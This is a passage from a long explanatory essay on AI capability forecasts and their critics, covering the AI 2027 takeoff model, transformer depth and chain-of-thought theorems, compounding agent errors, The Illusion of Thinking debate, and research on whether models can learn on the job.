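growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / efficiency<sup>β</sup>

A larger β means that new ideas become scarce sooner. If β were 1, every doubling of efficiency would halve the growth rate unless the company also doubled its research effort. The *AI 2027* timelines model had left out this effect, so in the model a company with a constant twofold boost from AI would, in effect, improve its software twice as fast forever.

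Once AI has automated research, better AI has better research taste, which produces better AI. Progress then speeds up only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the *AI 2027* takeoff model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. These times form another geometric series with a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings would take only 3.3 times as long as the first. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, so ten doublings would take 26 times as long as the first. Growth in compute and better coding still help, but the typical takeoff is slower than in the *AI 2027* model. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* model.

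The new model also put full coding automation about three to five years later. For the superhuman coder, the old time horizon model with Lifland's median settings gave January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model gave December 2031. The group divided the five-year difference from the earlier of the two dates as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
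|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The critics had been right about much of this, including the diminishing returns and the coding error, which are both part of the two-year item, and the compute bottleneck, which is the last item. The AI Futures Project said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. Lifland then added more time for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data, which moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032.

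The new model did not resolve titotal's main objection, because its preferred curve is still superexponential. When Kokotajlo switched to a plain exponential and kept his other settings, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved back five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030. The date therefore still depended on the shape of the curve and on whether the fast growth since 2024 would last. Kokotajlo suspected it would not, because he thought companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning and would have to slow down once it used most of their training compute.

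He was also nervous about relying so much on time horizons. It was unclear whether full automation needed an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years, and the fitting method could lower a model's measured horizon after it improved at some tasks. He would have preferred regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. In February 2026, a note from METR (2026) made a similar case. It presented a simpler model and suggested that time horizon was too poorly defined to set one of the key parameters, but that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work could narrow the range considerably.

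## 2025: the argument that a transformer computes too little at each step

The forecasts of 2025 mostly extended measured trends, and a trend can stop if the technology behind it reaches a limit. Some critics argued that language models have such a limit because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Taylor Lunt, who had called the takeoff forecast guesswork, argued against *AI 2027* largely on these grounds.

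Lunt divided thinking into shallow and deep. Shallow thinking is recall plus step-by-step processing, including arithmetic of any length. Deep thinking is the unconscious search that produces a clever joke, a business idea or a scientific insight. Lunt thought, from experience with coding, that models had become much better at shallow thinking but hardly any better at deep thinking. Lunt blamed the shape of the network for this.

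GPT-3 has 96 layers and each does only a few operations, so Lunt argued that it can't solve a problem that needs more than 96 steps to produce one token. Each layer has 49,152 units at its widest point, and Lunt thought that so much width lets a network memorise its training data instead of forming general ideas. The network might learn that correlation is not causation once for psychology and again for software tests, and never connect the two. Information also moves through the layers only in one direction, so the network can't return to an earlier layer when a line of thought fails. Lunt called chain of thought a hack that only partly makes up for this, and expected no superintelligence until companies changed the architecture.

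One commenter replied that the brain may be shallower than GPT-3. People can react consciously in about 200 milliseconds, and a neuron takes about one millisecond to affect its neighbours, so a reaction involves a chain of at most 200 neurons. Lunt answered that nobody thinks deeply in 200 milliseconds. That is true, but then an hour of human thought should be compared with a model's long chain of thought, which may contain thousands of passes through the network.

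### The Collatz example

Lunt's example of a problem with too many steps comes from the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. From 27, the sequence goes to 82, 41 and 124, climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. Lunt argued that a 96-layer network can't compute the next token after "The stopping time for the number 27 is" unless it has memorised the answer.

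A model that writes out its reasoning can work through the sequence one number at a time. It can write 82, then 41, then 124, and count the steps when it reaches 1. Each step is simple arithmetic and gets at least one full pass through the network. The difficulty is then reliability. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the model gets all 111 steps right 89% of the time, but at 99% accuracy this falls to 33%.

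The comparison of 111 steps with 96 layers also depends on what counts as a step. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so the next halving can be part of the same step. 27 then reaches 1 in 70 steps. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) treated a whole run of increases, followed by a whole run of halvings, as one "long step". 27 reaches 1 in 17 long steps. (This is the mathematician Ashvni Narayanan, not Arvind Narayanan of *AI as Normal Technology*.)

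To compute a long step, write the odd number n as 2<sup>k</sup>m − 1, with m odd. The sequence then rises k times and falls k′ times, and the result is:

((3/2)<sup>k</sup> × (n + 1) − 1) / 2<sup>k′</sup>

For 27, n + 1 is 28, or 4 × 7, so k is 2. Two increases give 9/4 × 28 − 1 = 62, and one halving gives 31.

Charton and Narayanan trained small transformers to do this in one go for odd numbers up to a trillion. Four layers read the number, and a fifth wrote the answer digit by digit. The best models were right 99.7% of the time on numbers they had almost never seen in training. They had clearly not memorised the answers, since they trained on about 300 million of the 500 billion possible examples.

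The models learned one pair of loop lengths, k and k′, at a time, and a given pair occurs in 1/2<sup>k+k′</sup> of odd numbers. The weakest model, which wrote its numbers in base 3, handled only k = k′ = 1 and so scored 25%. In most of the odd bases, roughly 70% of wrong answers were exactly the correct answer times a small power of two, because the model had done the arithmetic properly but stopped halving too soon. This is some evidence against Lunt's claim about width, at least for arithmetic.

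Lunt's claim about depth has better support. One of the two best models failed on every number that required 11 or more increases in a row. But only about one odd number in a thousand requires that many, so the model may have failed because it saw too few examples in training rather than because it had too few layers.

### Why the number of layers is not a strict limit

A network can sometimes do in a few layers what seems to require many steps. Suppose someone shuffles five cups eight times and asks where each cup ends up. Following the shuffles one at a time takes eight steps. A faster method combines neighbouring pairs of shuffles, all at once, into four equivalent shuffles, then combines those into two, and those into one. This takes three rounds. With 1,024 shuffles, ten rounds are enough. A transformer can do this because each layer processes every position in the text at the same time.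 *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proved that such shortcuts exist for every machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer needs at most 4 × log<sub>2</sub>(n) + 5 layers to do this for a sequence of n symbols, with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula, 45 layers are enough to follow 1,024 shuffles, and 96 layers are enough for about four million.

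They then trained transformers of different sizes on a version of the cup problem and recorded the longest sequence each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Their fitted curve rises from about 23 shuffles with six layers to about 310 with 24 layers. Width helped far less. Widening a six-layer network eightfold, from 128 to 1,024, raised the limit only from about 9 shuffles to 30. So Lunt was right that depth matters much more than width for this kind of work, but wrong to equate the number of layers with the number of steps.

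The shortcut works because any two shuffles combine into a single shuffle that is just as simple. Collatz steps don't combine this way, because whether a number rises or falls next depends on the result so far. For problems like this, a model that answers immediately probably has too few layers once there are enough steps.

### What the theorems prove

Complexity theory makes this limit precise. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. Circuits of simple logic gates can solve these problems with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. TC<sup>0</sup> probably excludes some basic tasks, such as deciding whether one point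 can be reached from another in a network of one-way streets.

They then asked how much a chain of thought adds, and found that it depends on how the chain's length grows with the input length, n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and some harder problems |
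| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in a time bounded by a power of n |

The proof builds a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each new token records one step of the machine: what it wrote, how it moved and what state it is in. The transformer uses attention to look up the earlier token that records what the machine last wrote at a given position. It can therefore carry out t steps of any program by generating t tokens.

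These results have several assumptions:

- The limit for immediate answers applies as inputs grow without end while the number of layers stays fixed. It says little about an input of any particular size.
- The numbers inside the network have a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.
- The exclusion of particular tasks relies on standard conjectures in complexity theory that nobody had proved at the time.
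- The Turing machine construction uses an idealised form of attention and slightly changes how the network scales its numbers.
- The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

Merrill and Sabharwal also warned that the chains could be too long to be practical. Even so, the theorems rule out the broad claim that transformers can't, even in principle, do long sequential reasoning. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) makes the same point but notes that a written chain can contain mistakes and may be ignored by later steps. Quanta Magazine (2025) was more sceptical, reporting in January that attempts to push transformers past their mathematical limits increasingly looked like short-term fixes.

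In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models depend on their chains by deleting the chains. They trained small transformers on a form of the cup problem with up to 128 shuffles. The models solved every length with a chain, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it before the final answer. On two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, deleting the chain lowered open models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as deleting the chain.

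The cup problem is the cleaner test because a finished chain for a mathematics problem often states the answer. Deleting that chain would lower accuracy even if the model had solved the problem some other way. He and colleagues found that when they kept only the first part of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer.

### The paper behind the "mathematical wall"

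In July 2025 Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin released a short paper that attracted little notice until Wired wrote about it. Gizmodo covered the paper in January 2026 under the headline *AI Agents Are Poised to Hit a Mathematical Wall, Study Finds*.

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, reasoned that a model given N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs about N<sup>2</sup> × d operations, so it can't do a task that needs more. They concluded that a model or agent will "unavoidably hallucinate" when a prompt contains a task for which the number of operations needed grows with the cube of the task's size or faster. In their proof, they cited the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that computers given more time can solve some problems they otherwise couldn't.

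The theorem is sound, but it doesn't support a conclusion about agents. The N<sup>2</sup> × d operations produce a single token, as Sikka and Sikka stated in another version of the paper. The network runs again for every token it writes, so the total computation grows with the length of the answer. One of their examples is listing every string of a given length. With two symbols and a length of ten, there are 1,024 strings, and a model can write them one after another. At a length of 40, there are over a trillion, too many for anyone to list in practice.

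The formula is also a poor guide to how much computation a model does on a short prompt. The paper reports that a small Llama model always used about 109 billion operations on 17 tokens. That model's vectors have 3,072 numbers, so N<sup>2</sup> × d is less than a million. The formula describes how one part of the computation grows on very long inputs, but other parts account for most of the computation on short ones.

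Two other examples are weaker than they look. Sikka and Sikka cited the textbook method of multiplying n-by-n matrices, which takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps, but mathematicians have known faster methods since 1969. They also argued that one agent can't check another's work, because proving that a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with about 10<sup>17</sup> others. Brute force, which the paper specified, does require that many comparisons, but a standard algorithm needs only about 400 million steps, and an agent can write and run it. Many other results, such as a mathematical proof or a route under a given length, are much easier to check than to find.

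The paper addressed reasoning models only briefly, saying that "intuitively" they don't escape the limit. Its first reason was that each token still takes the same amount of computation, but Merrill and Sabharwal's results had already answered this. Its second was that many hard tasks require far more tokens than models can generate in practice. This is a fair practical concern, but it depends on the token budget and the task, so it isn't a mathematical limit.

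Vishal Sikka's position was milder than the headlines. He told Wired that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations", as Landymore reports in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. An agent is a language model with components around it, so Sikka largely conceded that agents can do functional work, contrary to the headlines.

### What the network keeps between tokens

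Lunt also claimed that a model's working memory is "completely wiped" after every token. Lunt compared the model to a person who can think for only ten seconds at a time, writes down one word, forgets everything else and starts again from the words on the page.

Commenters on Lunt's post pointed out that this is wrong. The stored keys and values of earlier tokens remain available, and they contain much more information than the words themselves. If the network computes at layer 60 that a passage is sarcastic, layer 61 can use that result at every later token, even if no word in the text mentions sarcasm.

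Within the network, results still move only from lower layers to higher ones, a restriction that neuralese is meant to remove. Layers 61 and up can use what layer 60 computed, but layers 1 to 60 can't. If a 96-layer network reaches a conclusion at layer 60 and each later layer builds on the previous layer's conclusion, it can reach only 36 more before it runs out of layers. To continue, it has to write the result down as a token, which is why *State over Tokens* (2025) describes written reasoning as part of the model's computational state and not as an account of its thoughts.

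Lunt replied with a narrower objection, that the network may have to repeat work because it doesn't keep many of the intermediate values produced in the widest part of each layer. For example, if a layer finds weak evidence that a text is about politics, it can't use that evidence at the next token and has to start again. A commenter answered that the network can recompute those values from what it has kept, and that each wide part is only a layer or two deep. Lunt accepted that the problem was repeated work and not lost information, which makes it a question of efficiency.

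Kokotajlo agreed that the lack of recurrence probably held models back, but he doubted that it would stop them from reaching the superhuman coder milestone. He imagined a person who loses their short-term memory every ten seconds but has an implant that records their thoughts as text and keeps the text in view. The person would struggle at first but, after years of practice, would learn to think through the text. He argued that the first superhuman coder could be inefficient, just as the first aeroplanes were. Kokotajlo thought the milestone would probably arrive within about five years. Lunt guessed 2050 but called the number essentially worthless.

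The architecture could also change less than Lunt's argument suggests. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal studied looped transformers, which repeat a block of layers more times for longer inputs. They proved that these models can solve some problems with far fewer repetitions than the number of tokens a chain of thought would need.

### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

A model that can reason at any length may still make mistakes along the way. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in talks from 2023 onwards that models that write one token at a time are doomed for this reason. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

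The same calculation applies to the steps of an agent's work. At 95% reliability per step, an agent completes eight steps 66% of the time, 20 steps 36% of the time and 100 steps less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that no error can be undone. The last assumption matters most. An agent that made a mistake on 5% of steps, but repaired some of those mistakes before they did damage, would succeed more often than the formula predicts.

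| Mistakes repaired | Success over 8 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| Half | 82% | 8% | Almost never |
| 90% | 96% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 95% | 61% |

The success rate still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, but much more slowly. Reducing the rate of unrepaired errors tenfold lets the agent work for about ten times as long at the same success rate. LeCun's formula therefore sets no fixed limit on the length of a task. It can even support the optimists, because small gains in reliability let the agent complete much longer tasks.

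Checking the work at intervals helps too. If an agent that is 95% reliable at each step can test a 100-step task only at the end, it needs about 169 attempts on average, or nearly 17,000 steps. If it can test each block of ten steps and repeat only the blocks that fail, it needs about 167 steps on average. This explains why agents do so well at programming, where a test can often catch a mistake within seconds. Checking helps much less with a business plan, where the first sign of an error may come a year later. An error can also make further errors more likely if the agent treats it as fact and builds on it.

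### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's measurements in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a sample. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

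P(success) = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The formula also converts a 50% horizon into one for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is h × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.8), or about a third of h. For the same agent, the 80% horizon is 19 minutes, the 90% horizon is 9 minutes and the 99% horizon is 52 seconds.

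This is a problem for anyone who needs reliable agents, but it implies a modest delay. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it about three and a half years after.

Ord's model fits METR's data only roughly. It predicts that an agent's 50% horizon will be 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured 50% horizons four to six times as long. Real agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would suggest, and less often on long ones. The difference is large for tasks much longer than the horizon. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, Ord's formula gives a 0.4% chance of completing an eight-hour task, while the type of curve METR uses can give about 14%.

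One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent finds some long tasks easy and others impossible, its average success rate will fall more slowly than Ord's curve, even if each task has its own constant failure rate. Another is that agents correct some of their mistakes. Ord noted that people's success rates also fell more slowly than the model predicts, and suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes.

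### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. Models may have seen the answers to standard mathematics tests in training, so the researchers instead tested them on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in small steps, and used a program to check every move.

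The best known was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

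The researchers compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that didn't write out long chains of thought. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, while the reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five in River Crossing.

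The first widely read rebuttal was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with the model Claude Opus. It made three criticisms. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions exceed the models' output limits, and some models wrote that they were stopping for that reason. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with the three-person boat that the Apple team used, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. And when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of the full list of moves, several models wrote one correctly. Lawsen later said the paper had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

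The point about River Crossing is correct and invalidates the results for the larger puzzles. The point about output limits explains less of the models' failure. If each move takes about ten tokens, a ten-disc solution needs roughly 10,000, well within the limit of 64,000, and models were already failing by then. The list of moves alone would exceed the limit only at 13 discs or more. The program test shows that the models knew the algorithm, but textbooks commonly include a program for this puzzle, and a model can write one without keeping track of the discs.

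Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models easily solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. But in the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight discs, even when the researchers let them work through the solution a few moves at a time.

Compounding errors could account for much of the remaining collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle 97% of the time with five discs, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of the ability to reason, though the model is as reliable at the last move as at the first. Compounding errors don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles. They may have stopped early because the list of moves was so long.

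In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues tested this directly in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They split a 20-disc puzzle into its 1,048,575 single moves and gave each one to fresh copies of a small model, which saw only the current position and the strategy. The copies voted on each move until one answer was far enough ahead. The system made every move correctly, using a model that could not have come close to finishing the puzzle on its own. But the researchers had chosen the strategy and divided the work, and an agent on an unfamiliar project would have to do both itself.

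## 2025 to 2026: the argument that a trained model does not learn on the job or set its own goals

The copies that solved the million-move puzzle learned nothing from it, and their weights didn't change. Several critics in 2025 and 2026 thought this was a bigger obstacle to general agency than the number of layers. They argued that a trained model can't get better at a job by doing it and has only the goals someone gives it.

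In a widely read essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued that a trained model does not learn on the job. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at this work. A human editor might start out no better, he argued, but would notice what the audience liked and improve from month to month. With a model, he could only keep rewriting the prompt. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one a longer set of written instructions.

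Patel did see models learn within a session. After he rewrote a bad paragraph and explained why, the model could suggest a good next one, but it lost this understanding when the session ended. If AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, he would have expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person.

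An *AI 2027* co-author replied under the essay that this was their only serious disagreement, and gave the same milestone even odds by the end of 2028, because AI that could do all of a company's coding would speed up the search for better ways to learn. Patel (2025) responded to this argument in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He found it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that had occupied people for most of a century. Inventors don't need to have the ability they are trying to build, as people who couldn't fly built aircraft, but a researcher who forgets the lessons of each failed experiment will probably do the job badly.

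### What an agent keeps on its hundredth day

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that people should think of an agent almost as an employee or intern they would hire (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). Much of an employee's value comes from what they learn on the job.

Suppose an agent checks suppliers' invoices and reads and writes 200,000 tokens each working day. On day 12 it finds that one supplier, Harlow, bills for delivery a week late. On day 40 a manager tells it to ignore price differences below 2%, except with Harlow, whose contract is coming up for renewal. On day 100 a Harlow invoice arrives 1.5% too high. By that morning the agent has processed 19.8 million tokens.

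| Method | What it carries into day 100 | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Context window of 1 million tokens | Every word of the last five days | Everything before day 95, including both lessons |
| Notes of 500 tokens a day | A 49,500-token summary of all 99 days | 99.75% of the text, with any reason or exception the agent left out |
| Search over saved records | The exact words of any passage it finds | Passages it doesn't think to look for |
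| Monthly retraining | Habits that come up often in the training examples | Everything since the last update, and probably a remark that someone made once |

A bigger context window would help, but it would require more computation. A window that held all 99 days would need about 20 times as many attention comparisons per token as a window of a million tokens. The newsletter Understanding AI predicted that the limits of attention would slow the growth in task length "relatively soon".

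Summaries often record a decision but not the reason for it. Patel found that Claude Code, a coding agent, would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together because the summary left out the explanation. In the invoice example, an agent with a note that only said to ignore differences below 2% would do worse on day 100 than an agent with no note.

An agent can also apply a note too widely. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a student tired of reassurance asked for harsh criticism, and an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 saved a note about the request. The agent later reviewed a sound business argument ten times with the note and ten times without it. Without the note, it never claimed the argument had a flaw and praised it for rejecting a false choice, but with the note, it claimed a flaw every time and called the same move a straw man.

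Search gets harder when an answer depends on several records. If the agent finds each relevant passage 90% of the time, it finds all of them 73% of the time when it needs three and 35% when it needs ten.

Retraining is the only one of the four methods that changes the model itself. But somebody has to turn ordinary office records into useful training examples, and new training can overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, add that every update requires new evaluation and safety tests.

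### Facts that exist only in the context

In the *A Bear Case* discussion, the participant who compared Alice's work with Bob's argued more specifically that language models struggle with many interlinked facts that exist only in the context window.

A thought experiment from the same debate illustrates the objection. A model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context. To understand eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrix multiplication, and before that, what a matrix is. Within a single pass, each idea has to build on results from lower layers, and for the next token the network starts again from the bottom layer with the same weights. A student would spend months on the book, and her brain would change as she read. Sceptics say that the model's own notes wouldn't help, because it would have to make sense of them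 in the same way as the textbook.

Defenders of language models answer that the model can choose what to write. It could work out what a matrix does and explain it in words that suit its own early layers. Later tokens could look up the stored keys and values for that explanation. Reinforcement learning could reward the explanations that help. The theorems on chains of thought allow this in principle but don't show that training would produce such a model. Defenders also point out that AI research may need few wholly new concepts, because most of its mathematics is already in the training data.

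*CL-bench* (2026) tests a milder version of the problem, with tasks that depend on material that experts made up or took from obscure sources. When the researchers removed that material from a sample of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1, the best performer, solved 0.9% of them, so the benchmark measures what models learn from their context. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve methods for getting more out of the context did little better than putting the whole text in the prompt. But the longest contexts had 65,000 tokens, about a third of one day's work for the invoice agent.

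### Memory and retraining in the experiments of 2026

Tablan and colleagues gave agents a searchable memory without changing the models' weights. The agents attempted each of 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks four times, and after every attempt they could save a rule for next time. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.8% of attempts without the memory, and in 39.7% when it had the memory and was given the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Mistral Large, a weaker open model, did 1.6 times as well with the memory as without it when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as well when it was given corrections. Each model also improved when it used the rules the other had saved.

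These gains came on repeats of the same tasks, so an agent could succeed by finding an old answer. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections. It still failed every attempt at the other 62, although it received the right actions after each failure. The feedback was also free of errors, which is rare for feedback from a manager. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

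*Learning on the Job* therefore mostly tests retention. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) takes the wider view that a model should become more competent as the world changes. It compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and finds that none did well throughout.

They first taught the model three unrelated skills in turn: using tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. A method that rewrites the prompt raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new examples while pulling it towards its own earlier answers, was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three.

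The researchers then gave the model facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Self-distillation now did badly, and its F1 score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 (F1 measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1). A reinforcement learning method handled the changes better, averaging 1.6 points above the untrained model. But it got worse in a third test, which involved predicting share prices from annual reports and had a reward that was mostly noise.

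Some researchers hope that test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights while it is in use, will solve the problem. This amounts to learning on the job only if the model keeps the changes. The version in this comparison reset the weights after each input, so it carried nothing forward and hardly changed any score.

The most realistic of the four tests used linked actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. A playbook of advice from earlier attempts raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. On ten-step chains, every version's success rate was close to zero. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the ranking of methods may not hold for leading models.

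*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested stronger models on work closer to the hundredth day on a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five linked assignments, and the agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, it reviews updates to a chip design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security and writes a notice for customers, reusing its earlier results. The best performer, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one try at each and 47.7% when it could revise once after feedback. With the revisions, it completed 28 of the 120 tasks.

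These scores are weaker evidence about learning than the exam's name suggests. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average and the agent must meet all of them, so an agent that met each one independently 97% of the time would pass only 44% of assignments. The automatic grader also disagreed with human graders on about 3% of requirements, or nearly one per assignment. Assignments that the agent never reached counted as failures. Counting only the tasks where it reached the assignment, Opus 5 passed the second, third, fourth and fifth assignments 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the time. These rates do not decline steadily, but the harder tasks had already dropped out.

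The exam also had no control group of agents that lost their memory between tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the 47.7% came from experience and how much from ability the model already had. It left out Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model that was out by June.

### How much experience a model needs

Even a model that can learn on the job may need too many examples to be worth teaching. In his December essay, Patel described a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said they could easily train a model to do this. Patel thought it wouldn't be worth the trouble. If the job takes five minutes a day, a model would save about 19 hours a year, and collecting and labelling images for one laboratory could easily take longer. A person learns the task while working,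 along with many other small tasks that differ between workplaces.

Patel also saw a contradiction in AI companies paying for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. This would be wasted effort if models that learn on the job were close, so he took the spending as a sign that they were not. But companies might have reason to pay for this training either way, because teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepted that for browsers, but said that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

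Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had described the gap as one of degree in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He guessed that people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he thought they were improving at both. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that no company had yet made this easy.

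Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations of computation, and he expected training runs of 10<sup>27</sup> soon. If the problem were fully solved, so that an AI learned as much from each operation as a person does, one such run could fit more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. He expected companies to automate AI research before reaching that efficiency, by using far more data and computing power than a person needs.

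Patel agreed that the effect would be large, since copies of a model could pool what they learned in different jobs, but he expected it to grow gradually. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, and the next thousand would learn less. He predicted that a company would release something it called continual learning in 2026 and that matching how well people learn might take another five to ten years.

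### Sutton's case for experience and reward

Patel thinks language models lack a way to learn on the job. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, went further in a September 2025 interview with him, arguing that the models start with the wrong kind of training. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next, whereas an agent that acts can predict what will happen, see what does happen, and correct itself. Sutton also argued that predicting the next token is not a real goal, because it changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to do.

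In Sutton's alternative, a reward defines the goal, and the agent learns throughout its life instead of in a separate training phase. Because rewards may be years apart, the agent also learns a value function, V, which estimates how much reward will follow from its present situation. Leaving out any discount for delay, the standard update is:

V(now) ← V(now) + α × (reward + V(next) − V(now))

The number α sets how fast the agent learns. Suppose an agent running a start-up estimates a 10% chance of success, and signing a large customer raises this to 15%. With an α of 0.1, its estimate for the earlier situation rises to 10.5%, and it becomes more likely to repeat the actions that won the customer. It can therefore learn from the deal before receiving any reward, years before the company succeeds or fails.

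Patel replied that imitation and experience can work together, because pretraining makes a model good enough to earn some rewards and reinforcement learning can then improve it. Leading models already had both kinds of training by 2025, so Sutton's point about goals fits pretraining better than the finished products. If Kokotajlo was right that practice on varied tasks carries over to new ones, a model could also learn to pursue goals in general without a special module.

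Sutton's objection is harder to answer for the period after release. The model usually stops practicing then, and its earlier practice took place in environments that engineers had built. The invoice agent receives no reward for processing invoices well and has no value function to update.

### LeCun's case for world models

Besides his argument about compounding errors in how language models produce text, Yann LeCun objects to what they learn from. He has often pointed out in talks that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works. The comparison is rough, because most of what the eye sees is repetitive, and children who are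 blind from birth still develop normal intelligence.

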